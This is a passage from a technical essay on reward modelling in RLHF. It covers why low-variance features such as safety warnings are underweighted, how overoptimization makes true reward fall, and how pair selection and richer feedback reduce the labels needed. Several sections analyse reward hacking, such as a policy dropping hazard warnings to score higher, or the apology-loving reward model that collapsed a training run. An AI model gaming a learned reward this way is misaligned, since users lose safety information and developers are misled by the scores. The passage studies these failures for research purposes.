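In the running example, people care about hazard disclosure exactly as much as completeness, but a ridge fit to comparisons with ρ = 0.01 gives completeness a weight of 0.96 and disclosure a weight of 0.0025. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If warnings differ only slightly in clarity, a model that ignores disclosure ranks about 0.3% of pairs differently from the true reward, and people are almost evenly split on those pairs. So its accuracy at predicting their choices is about 0.001 percentage points lower than the true reward's, a difference far too small to detect with 100,000 test comparisons.

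Statisticians have long known that variance is a poor guide to importance. In 1982 Ian Jolliffe warned against dropping low-variance principal components before a regression, because they can matter a great deal for prediction. The problem here is worse in one respect, because the components that concerned Jolliffe help to predict the data at hand, whereas disclosure predicts almost nothing until a policy starts to change it.

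### Three reasons for a small eigenvalue

The most obvious reason is that the sampled responses rarely differ much in the relevant respect, so the labels contain little information about it, whatever model is trained on them.

In a second case, the responses do differ, but the model represents the difference weakly. Suppose the clarity of warnings varies as much as completeness does, but the model stores it at a hundredth of the scale. The ridge penalty suppresses it just as before. But the clarity of warnings now accounts for half of the variance in reward, and ignoring it lowers accuracy from about 78% to 68%. Jolliffe warned about this kind of case. Developers can notice it and respond with a weaker penalty or better features.

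The third reason is that the difference shows only in rare prompts. If one prompt in 2,500 is about mixing cleaning products, and half the responses to it leave out the warning, the within-prompt variance is 0.25 on those prompts and 0.0001 averaged over all prompts. Accuracy would be about 3 percentage points lower on those prompts but would hardly change overall.

These cases also differ in how easily a policy can make things worse. We can measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model that the change requires, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). It takes a divergence of at least m²/(2v) to shift the mean of a normally distributed feature with variance v by m, and at least log(1/p) to always give a kind of response that the reference model gives with probability p.

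| Why the eigenvalue is small | Accuracy lost by ignoring disclosure (percentage points) | Divergence needed to make warnings one point less clear, or always omit them |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings differ slightly in clarity | 0.001 | 5,000 nats |
| One response in 10,000 omits the warning | 0.001 | 9.2 nats |
| Half of responses omit it, on one prompt in 2,500 | 0.001 overall, 3 on those prompts | 0.7 nats on those prompts |
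| Clarity varies widely, but the model stores it at a hundredth of its scale | 10 | 0.5 nats |

The first three rows have the same eigenvalue and the same test accuracy, yet the policy can go wrong thousands of times more easily in the third than in the first.

It isn't always clear which reason applies to a real reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs of responses in which one response had a specific flaw. In the legal and professional pairs, the flawed response matched the good one in length and structure. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of test pairs on average, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly only 21% of the time when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats.

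A weight that the ridge penalty had shrunk to zero would give about 50%, so this model must reward something that goes with missing caveats, perhaps a confident tone. Liu, Bo and colleagues found the directions in the final internal state that separated flawed from good responses in pairs the model got wrong, then removed those directions from the reward head without retraining. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models represented these differences well enough but weighted them badly. However, a language model had written the flawed legal answers, so the edit may have worked partly by removing a reward for that model's style.

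Inspecting a reward model's components may not answer the question either. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that, in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, a component's measured contribution to the score did not predict the effect of swapping its output between two responses.

### From a blind spot to a loss

Now suppose a policy trained on the learned reward raises z1 by 2 and lowers z2 by 5. It might cover many more combinations of cleaning products and leave out five warnings. With weights of 1 and 0, the learned reward rises by 2, while the true reward falls by 3. (With the fitted weights of 0.96 and 0.0025, the learned reward rises by 1.9.)

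Whether training leads there depends on how common the harmful answers were before training. Suppose they are two points more complete than the others on average and score five points lower on disclosure, and nothing else affects disclosure. Disclosure could then have a variance of 0.0001 if harmful answers made up one answer in 250,000 on every prompt, or one in 100 on one prompt in 2,500 and none on the rest.

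The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward, here z1. If completeness is normally distributed with variance 1 among answers of each kind, the average completeness of each kind rises by 1/β, and the odds of a harmful answer grow by a factor of e^(2/β). If harmful answers end up with a share q, the average true reward is

1/β − 3q.

As β shrinks, this rises until q reaches 21%, then falls until q reaches 79%.

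| Harmful answers before training | True reward starts to fall at | True reward stops falling at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250,000, on all prompts | 17.5 nats | 33 nats |
| 1 in 100, on one prompt in 2,500 | 1.8 nats | 7.5 nats |

Picking the best of n candidates has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1.8 nats corresponds to the best of about 15 and 17.5 nats to the best of about 100 million. A harmful kind of answer that is equally rare everywhere is therefore no threat at ordinary levels of optimisation. On the rare prompts, however, the damage starts early. Between 1.8 and 7.5 nats, the average learned reward on them rises from about 2.1 to 4.5 while the true reward falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Even an evaluation of the policy's true reward could miss this, because only one prompt in 2,500 is of this kind. The true reward's eventual recovery is an artefact of letting completeness grow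 without limit.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a reward that includes a feature people's choices happened to favour in training. In its example with two possible responses, RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable ones, although the reward looked predictive in training. This illustrates the amplification of small errors that Higuchi and colleagues warn about.

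*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a similar failure in a training run. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, the policy kept apologising, which raised its score, and training collapsed. The reward model's training data may have contained too few needless apologies for it to learn that they were bad, but the case study doesn't establish this.

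### Omitted attributes and regret

A policy with no tendency to produce harmful answers may still produce them if something forces it to choose between completeness and disclosure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with L attributes, all of which people want more of, and a limit on which combinations are feasible. An agent optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little of an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher on the proxy.

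That need not make people worse off overall. If space in an answer is limited and each extra point of completeness displaces one point of disclosure, z1 + z2 stays constant. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if the feasible states above each level of utility form a bounded set and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the first condition means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is. In the running example, the first point of completeness might displace half a warning, and later points might displace several.

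The ridge fit gives disclosure a weight of only 0.0025, so the policy would still lower disclosure by as many as 385 points to raise completeness by one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that every gain in the proxy is a true gain if the agent keeps all omitted attributes fixed and the proxy scores the others as people would at those fixed levels. For small changes, it is enough that the agent wastes no resources and the proxy includes the attributes that currently provide the most utility for the resources they use. A reward model learns the attributes that vary most in the data, rather than selecting them by this criterion.

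Predicting comparisons accurately also gives only a limited guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error implies low regret, the shortfall from the best policy. But for any fixed error, there are data distributions for which a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has high regret. The paper finds similar problems when training keeps the policy near a reference. The running example shows why "low enough" depends on the data. Suppose harmful answers have probability p in the data, and the reward model is off by five points on each because it ignores the missing warning. The average squared error is then 25p. Making these answers rarer in the data brings this error as close to zero as one likes, but a policy that always gives them does just as much harm.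 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also links this problem to changes in distribution and compares it to feedback loops in data analysis, where a conclusion affects which data come next.

The most pessimistic result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward over outcomes, and ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Catastrophe here means results worse than a safety threshold that even an uninformed policy would meet.

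In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome with probability a. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability at least V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))]

bits. With p = 0.001, a = 0.000001 and V = 0.5, the bracket is about 4 and the total about 4 million bits. At one bit per comparison, this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy needs a safe first choice for each of about a million possibilities.

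The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of independence: as in the theory by Aouad and colleagues, learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward, and argue that generalizing within these groups is unlikely to help much. Their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same environments. If each were instead possible independently with probability one in a million, a group of ten million would almost always contain a possible one, and the factor of a million would shrink to about one. The theorem is therefore a warning about rewards with very little shared structure, and it is unclear whether human values are like that.

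Their other main result is more encouraging. If policies that looked equally good beforehand differ in quality, then no matter how few bits the designers provide, some proxy optimised to a moderate level will do better than an uninformed policy. The result doesn't guarantee that any particular learned reward is such a proxy.

### Pessimism and coverage

A developer could also have the policy avoid changes whose value the comparisons leave uncertain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this approach for rewards linear in known features. They first proved that the squared error of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit on the compared pairs shrinks roughly as d/n for d features, which matches the earlier approximation. Missing disclosure entirely adds only 0.0002 to this error, so the total can be small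 even when the estimated weight on disclosure is far off.

The pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated value. If the policy changes the average features by m, the penalty is a constant b times

√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. For normally distributed features, this quantity measures how far the policy goes beyond what the data cover. Raising completeness by 2 gives √(4/2) = 1.4. Lowering disclosure by 5 as well gives √(4/2 + 25/0.0002) = 354, so the penalty is 250 times as large. With 100,000 comparisons, a penalty of one standard error would be at least 0.009 for the first change and 2.2 for the combined change. The combined change would then have a negative score even if the fitted weight on disclosure were zero.

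Zhu and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most about b times the same measure for the best policy. As in the analysis by Li, Yang and Wang, the data only need to cover what the best policy does. Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case with four actions in which the policy based on the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. The ordinary fit can fail in this way when an action that people have rarely judged wins by luck and looks better than it is.

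A drawback of pessimism is that it penalises a large improvement in disclosure as heavily as a large decline. It also works only for differences that show up in the model's features. If those features are the same with and without the warning, leaving the warning out adds nothing to the penalty. The exact method may be impractical for neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to the original one serves a similar purpose.

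### The overoptimization curve

The classic measurements of what happens as optimisation continues come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the divergence, it followed

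d(a − bd) for picking the best of n responses, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues had chosen this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They also explained why simple noise can't produce such a decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a one-point rise in the proxy score comes with an average rise in true reward of

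Var(reward)/(Var(reward) + Var(noise)).

This is below 1 but never negative, so optimisation becomes less efficient without becoming harmful. The gold score did fall, so the proxies' errors must have had a different structure. Large errors on rare answers, as in the example above, would be one such structure, but the experiments don't show whether they caused the fall.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much data did. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If that held generally, held-out tests would measure most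 of what matters, which would be reassuring.

But this set-up can't reveal errors that the gold model shares. The gold model learned from human comparisons too, so it may give little weight to anything that hardly varied in them. If a policy stopped giving warnings that the gold model had never learned to reward, the gold score would not fall. The measured decline could therefore understate the loss to people.

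*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes direct alignment methods such as DPO well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting the objective for length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as one would expect if those features are leading patterns.

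Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak depends on data and found the slow √min(log M, K) growth described earlier. They also cite work showing that pessimistic adjustments and combinations of several reward models can reduce overoptimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising divergence alone helped less. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

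### Separate spectra for rewards and policies

So far, one spectrum has described how responses vary in the data, and we have treated what the policy can do separately. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, put both into one model. Each policy π and each reward r is a list of coefficients, one for each direction j. The policy eigenvalue μ_π,j limits how far a policy can go along direction j, since its coefficient there is at most √μ_π,j in size. The reward eigenvalue μ_r,j limits the reward's coefficient in the same way. A known map M connects the two, and in the simplest case it multiplies the policy's coefficient by a number ν_j. The payoff is

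F(π, r) = Σ ν_j π_j r_j/μ_r,j.

The learner chooses n policies in advance and receives a noisy numerical score for each, rather than comparisons between them. It fits the reward by ridge regression and outputs the policy with the highest estimated payoff.

Putting in the largest possible coefficients shows that direction j can change the payoff by at most √ζ_j, where

ζ_j = ν_j² μ_π,j/μ_r,j.

Bhatia and colleagues divide n queries equally among the J leading directions of the policy space. A larger J leaves fewer directions unexplored but allows fewer repeated queries in each direction to average out the noise.

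The best J balances these two aims. Suppose ζ_j falls as j^(−β). (This β is a decay exponent and has nothing to do with the strength of policy optimisation.) Ignoring everything beyond direction J costs about J^(−β). Each explored direction gets n/J queries, so its estimate has a variance of about J/n, and J such directions add up to J²/n. The two costs are equal at J = n^(1/(β+2)), which gives a shortfall of order

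n^(−β/(β+2)), with β = β_π + β_M − β_r,

where β_π, β_M and β_r are the decay exponents for the policy eigenvalues, the map and the reward eigenvalues. This rate assumes that the policy can move freely in all directions up to a total size limit, in which case a small error in the estimated reward has only a second-order effect on the payoff. For more general sets of policies, the guaranteed exponent is half as large.

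The simulation used β_π = 1.75, β_r = 1 and the identity map, so β = 0.75 and the predicted exponent is 0.27. The measured exponent was 0.28. The agreement is good, but the simulation follows the theory's assumptions. Going from 256 to 4,096 queries reduces the shortfall by a factor of only 2.1 under the predicted exponent and 2.2 under the measured one. At the predicted rate, halving the shortfall takes about 13 times as many queries.

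The minus sign in front of β_r comes from the division by μ_r,j in the payoff. If the reward eigenvalues fall faster while the policy eigenvalues and the map stay the same, late directions have a larger effect on the payoff, so the learner can't ignore them. This is surprising, because a reward whose eigenvalues fall quickly is simpler and ought to be easier to learn.

In explaining this, Bhatia and colleagues write that the rate improves as the reward class grows, and add in brackets that β_r increases. The first claim agrees with the formula, but a larger class has eigenvalues that fall more slowly, so β_r must decrease. A smaller problem is that they define β_M as the decay exponent of the map's singular values. Because ζ_j contains ν_j squared, the formula is correct only if β_M is the exponent of ν_j².

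The effect also depends on the choice of map. Setting ν_j = μ_r,j cancels the division and turns the payoff into the plain sum Σ π_j r_j. Then ζ_j = μ_π,j μ_r,j and β = β_π + β_r, so faster reward decay helps. The original formula therefore doesn't show that simple human values are harder to learn.

The role of the policy spectrum does carry over. Under either map, a direction matters less if the policy can't move far along it, and the rate improves when β_π is larger. The query rule also concentrates on directions along which the policy could move furthest, whereas the usual practice is to label whatever responses the reference model writes.

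### When the tail is harmless

For a linear reward, the difference between the learned and true gains of a policy is exactly

Σ (ŵ_i − w_i)m_i,

where ŵ_i and w_i are the fitted and true weights on feature i, and m_i is how far the policy moves its average. An error in a weight does no harm if the policy doesn't move along that direction. In the running example, a policy that raises completeness by 2 and lowers disclosure by 0.02 gains 1.98 in true reward, even if the reward model has learned nothing about disclosure.

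There is a good argument that this is the usual case. The bound that Aouad and colleagues used for the whole reward also applies to the reward model's error. If the error is normally distributed among reference responses with variance ε, the learned reward can overstate the true gain of a policy within divergence K by at most √(2Kε). If K = 10, the reward variance is 1 and 1% of it is unlearned, the overstatement is at most 0.45 points, while the largest possible gain in true reward is 4.5. For disclosure alone, the limit is 0.045. Under these conditions, a good held-out score guarantees that the learned reward can't overstate the policy's gain by much, because the low variance that makes a direction hard to learn also makes it hard for the policy to move along.

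Other considerations support the same conclusion. People may not care about most low-variance directions, and optimizing the learned reward doesn't push a policy along those unrelated to it. Although their own theorem is pessimistic, Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign.

However, the bound depends on the errors having thin tails, and things people care about strongly are often rare events with large consequences. A warning missing from one answer in 10,000 has the same variance as a slight difference in wording, but a policy needs only 9.2 nats to omit the warning every time. The argument also applies prompt by prompt, so a small average error gives little protection on unusual prompts, where harm can begin at less than 2 nats, as in the earlier example.

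The case for benign tails is weaker still for agents that act over many steps, because small departures add up. An agent that diverges from its reference by 0.1 nats per step has diverged by 10 nats after 100 steps, enough to follow a course of action that the reference would take about once in 22,000 attempts. Agents also face more of the trade-offs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since time, money and computing power used for one goal are unavailable for another. The tail is probably harmless in most cases for a chatbot with light fine-tuning and ordinary prompts, but low error on sampled responses is weak evidence that it is harmless for an agent under strong optimisation.

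## Ways to learn the same preferences from fewer labels

Estimating the weight on hazard disclosure to within half a point takes at least 16/λ comparisons, where λ is the difference variance. Here λ is 0.0002, so the minimum is 80,000. Liu and colleagues report that their team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 80,000 comparisons would take 27 to 40 weeks and cost $8,000 to $56,000.

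Developers can reduce the number of labels needed by changing which responses people compare, which changes λ. They can also start from a kernel that fits human preferences better, reduce the noise in the labels, or ask people for more than which response they prefer. In theory, changing the responses reduces the number of labels by far the most.

### Sampling from the current policy

In on-policy sampling, people compare responses from the policy as it trains, not only from the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses why this helps, using the within-prompt covariance of the features, the same matrix that determines what can be learned from comparisons. Its coverage number C is the largest ratio, across all feature directions, of the variance under the ideal policy to the variance under the policy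 that writes the responses.

A learner that sees only responses from the starting policy provably needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, in the worst case, to estimate the policy's parameters to within ε. A learner that draws each new batch from its latest policy needs about C ln(1/ε). With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million comparisons against 46,000, ignoring constants. The second learner needs fewer because each batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch covers the relevant directions better. The logarithmic rate applies while poor coverage is the bottleneck. It can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because with noisy choices the standard error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, whichever pairs people see.

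The analysis also assumes that every direction varies under the ideal policy, but hazard disclosure may not vary. If the clarity of warnings is normally distributed, training shifts its average but leaves its variance at 0.0001, so on-policy sampling doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. If omissions are rare, they become even rarer in on-policy samples as the policy learns to avoid them.

On-policy sampling does help when the policy drifts towards the mistake. In the earlier example, where harmful answers score five points lower on disclosure, the true reward starts to fall once harmful answers make up 21% of all answers. At that point the difference variance of disclosure is about 8, and a handful of comparisons would be enough to detect the problem. If the drift affects only one prompt in 2,500, the variance averaged over all prompts is about 0.003, and detecting the problem takes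 at least about 4,800 comparisons. On-policy sampling therefore corrects the mistake only after the policy has started to go wrong, and does so slowly when the affected prompts are rare.

### Asking where the model is uncertain

A learner can also choose which pairs to compare. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) maintain a design matrix V, which is the sum of δδᵀ over all comparisons so far plus a small multiple of the identity, where δ is the feature difference of a pair. After n random comparisons, V has eigenvalues of about nλ_i. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), so it is largest for pairs that differ along directions with small eigenvalues.

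After 7,000 random comparisons, the matrix entry is about 14,000 for completeness and 1.4 for disclosure. One pair that differs by one point in disclosure adds 1 to the disclosure entry, as much as 5,000 random pairs would. The query rule of Bhatia and colleagues has a similar effect because it concentrates on directions in which the policy could move furthest.

Selecting pairs this way requires fewer human labels but more generated text. If one response in 10,000 omits the warning, a developer has to generate about 160,000 responses to find 16 omissions, but people have to judge only 16 pairs. Selection helps much less if the warnings differ slightly in clarity. Even the most extreme pair in a million would differ by only about 0.07 points, and the minimum would still be more than 3,000 comparisons.

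Which uncertainty a learner should reduce depends on how the reward will be used. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide confidence interval for the reward difference between two responses may not be worth narrowing if it lies entirely above zero, because it is already clear which response people prefer. They divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference, which favours near-ties. This is sensible if the goal is to predict which response people prefer. But training a policy to balance completeness against warnings also requires estimating how bad an omission is, so the width of the interval matters even when the sign of the difference is clear.

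Exploration can also waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that favour responses whose reward might be high. One of its examples has one good response and two bad ones. The algorithm's estimates of how the bad responses compare with the good one are uncertain, so it keeps selecting the two bad ones for people to compare with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the range of possible rewards and β the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. For R/β = 20, that is about 240 million rounds. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and their regret bound for this method has no term exponential in R/β.

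Experiments on uncertainty-guided queries have had mixed results. In simulations, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs by information gain gave better annotations when budgets were tight. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit when training language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, with other models as judges. Active selection did no better than random pairs on win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though it did protect one fragile 2-billion-parameter model from collapses in general ability.

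However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and there is a theoretical reason to expect little from it. The method picked the prompts on which the policy's outputs varied most, then the pairs of outputs with the largest predicted difference in reward. If the predictions are roughly right, the labels for those pairs are the easiest to guess, so collecting them adds the least information.

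### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. It compared four algorithms on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64.

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy throughout | Two random responses |
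| Periodic | Retrained after every 400 batches | Two random responses |
| Online | Updated after every batch | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Updated after every batch | The pair out of 16 responses with the most uncertain outcome |

The algorithm measures uncertainty with 100 small networks added on top of the reward model's final features. Each network estimates the probability that one response beats the other, and the algorithm picks the pair whose estimates vary most. This rule tends to avoid obvious choices, for which the estimates are all close to 0 or all close to 1. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it paired "positive" with "Neutral", whereas the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

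In the experiment, the information-directed algorithm matched the offline one at 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, a tenfold gain. Asghari and colleagues then fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate and extended both curves, on which a million labels would match a billion offline ones. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. It assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

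A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices and also judged the final policies, so no people took part in the experiment. The simulated choices included random noise but no disagreement between annotators. As with the gold model of Gao and colleagues, neither the training nor the evaluation can reveal errors in the reward model itself.

A theory with a fixed spectrum could plausibly explain a several-fold saving in labels from pair selection alone. Picking the most different pair out of 16 responses, instead of a random pair, multiplies the variance of the difference in a normally distributed feature by about 6.5. For a rare omission, the factor is 8, though the algorithm can't pick the most different pair for every feature at once.

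A constant factor does not grow with the number of labels, though. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent of the information-directed curve must be roughly 2.2 times that of the offline curve. In kernel theory, enlarging some eigenvalues is not enough to raise the exponent, so exploration would have to change how the target's power is spread over the patterns. A moving policy and adapting features could both do this, but the experiment did not measure a spectrum.

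Part of the gain may come from more stable training rather than from more informative labels. Earlier online algorithms tended to collapse after some training, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Without the constant, the online algorithms would have learned less from the same labels.

### Pairs built to differ in one respect

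Developers can write informative pairs instead of searching for them. Suppose every pair consists of an answer with the toxic-gas warning and the same answer without it. The difference variance of disclosure is then 1, and the minimum number of comparisons falls from 80,000 to 16.

| How developers choose pairs, if one response in 10,000 omits the warning | Difference variance of disclosure | Minimum comparisons |
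|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.0002 | 80,000 |
| The pair out of 16 that differs most in disclosure | 0.0016 | 10,000 |
| The same answer with and without the warning | 1 | 16 |

(In practice it would take about 20, because such choices are slightly less informative than even ones.)

This requires someone to know which respect to vary. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, leave this to a language model, which lists the attributes that should determine quality and rewrites existing answers to be better or worse in one of them. No one has to label these pairs, because the direction of the rewrite determines which answer is preferred. To stop the reward model from learning side effects of the rewriting, such as changes in length, the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trains the model to score them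 as ties.

The new method raised a 9-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, and on the benchmark's safety questions from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier augmentation method reached 83.5% overall and 73.1% on safety, but did better than the new method on the hardest chat questions. The gains required no new human labels, so the extra information came from what the language model had already learned about good answers. If the language model misses an attribute or misidentifies which version people prefer, the constructed pairs can't correct the error.

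Contrast pairs also contain little information about trade-offs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports this problem in experiments with simulated robot arms. The robot infers which features from a given list a person's demonstrations neglected, then asks about those. In simulation, this raised the reward by 13% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to attend to also helped. But in simulations with one neglected feature, answers based on that feature alone improved the reward at first and then made it worse, because they contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

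Similarly, the model could overestimate how much people care about warnings if they judge these simple pairs more reliably than ordinary ones. It would be better to ask people to choose between a response with the warning and one that lacks it but is a point more complete. In the running example, people would be evenly split, which makes the comparison as informative as possible, and their choices would also measure the trade-off directly.

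### Starting from a better kernel

Preference pretraining trains a reward model on a large amount of easy-to-collect preference data before fine-tuning it on the scarce human labels. Pretraining on forum votes helped in WorldPM, probably because it improved the kernel. But if forum answers rarely vary in hazard disclosure, the votes, like the final labels, provide little information about how people value it.

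A more drastic option is to give most directions an eigenvalue of zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this by fitting each person's preferences only to dimensions that a language model had named. The advantage over random directions grew over the 20 choices that each person made, because accuracy with the named dimensions kept rising while accuracy with random directions levelled off. However, a model confined to named dimensions cannot learn anything outside them, however many labels it gets.

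### More information in each answer

A comparison gives at most one bit, and people could easily provide more information. One option is to ask how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses preference strength to train reward models from less data. A strength rating adds little when the responses are evenly matched. When they differ by two points, though, a bare choice is only a third as informative as a noisy measurement of the difference, so a reliable rating could provide as much information as about three comparisons.

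People can also pick the best of several responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that this is worth the effort when human labels are the bottleneck. It states that a simple tournament finds the best of N with at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. A tournament among eight responses takes three rounds and seven comparisons, and its result gives at most three bits of information. Picking the best of N therefore saves effort only if people can spot the best response at a glance, as they might with images.

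Annotators can convey much more in words. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), they name the respects in which two attempts differ and say which attempt is better in each. A single reward model takes both the attempt and the name of the respect as input. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) keeps the ordinary choice and adds a reason in free text, to make the model rely less on spurious cues. Reasons should help most when a feature is rare. If a missing warning turns up once in 7,000 comparisons, an annotator can name it in a sentence, but a bare choice doesn't distinguish it from the many other differences between the two answers.

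Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a structured version of this. After each choice, their software showed participants three statements about what the choice suggested they valued, such as emotional depth in films. Some participants could confirm or remove each statement, and others could change its strength. The answers went into the penalty term, so it pulled the fitted weights towards what people had said as well as towards zero. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with using the named dimensions alone.

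| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The feedback helped most after a few choices and hardly at all by the end. People also preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes, even where the feedback had not improved predictions. Their approval is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned their preferences.

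Written principles can enter the fit in the same way. Suppose a developer writes that omitting a toxic-gas warning is as bad as losing one point of completeness, give or take half a point. If that is true, the sentence can replace at least 80,000 random comparisons. But for low-eigenvalue features like this one, the principle almost entirely determines the fitted weight, so the comparisons would hardly correct a mistake in it. If the true weight were 1 but the principle put it at 3, and the penalty pulled towards 3 with ρ = 0.01, the fitted weight would be 2.995.

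### Repeated labels and careful labels

Asking several people about the same pair reduces noise but uses labels that could have gone to new pairs. In a linear model, four labels on one pair carry as much information on average as one label on each of four pairs, but repetition makes rare features easier to miss. In the running example, 7,000 different pairs have a 25% chance of containing no omission. With four labels per pair, 7,000 labels cover only 1,750 pairs, and the chance rises to 70%.

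Taking a majority vote also discards information. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes it as the standard way to combine several annotators' labels. For a close choice, the majority of three votes carries only three-quarters of the information in the separate votes.

Evidence from other labelling tasks mostly favours spreading labels over more examples. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concluded that labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, if the workers are good enough. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets for labelling emotions, and spreading the labels over more items worked better at every budget. On one set of recordings, a first extra vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 nats and a second by only 0.22.

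Repeated labeling is more useful for finding out what a group thinks of a particular pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that one person's rating agreed with the full panel's choice on 76% to 78% of prompts where AI ratings of the responses were far apart, but on only about half of those where the AI ratings were close. It recommends two raters for the clear cases and three for the rest. That makes sense for a test set, where each label has to be right. Training a reward model doesn't require the right label for every close pair, because it combines evidence from many of them.

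None of this helps with errors that annotators share. More careful labelling can, and it may improve a reward model more than a larger dataset would. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that a 2-billion-parameter reward model performed better when trained on 20,000 human-labelled samples with strict quality control than on 240,000 samples labelled by GPT. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so label quality may not fully explain the result.

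### Differences that nothing flags

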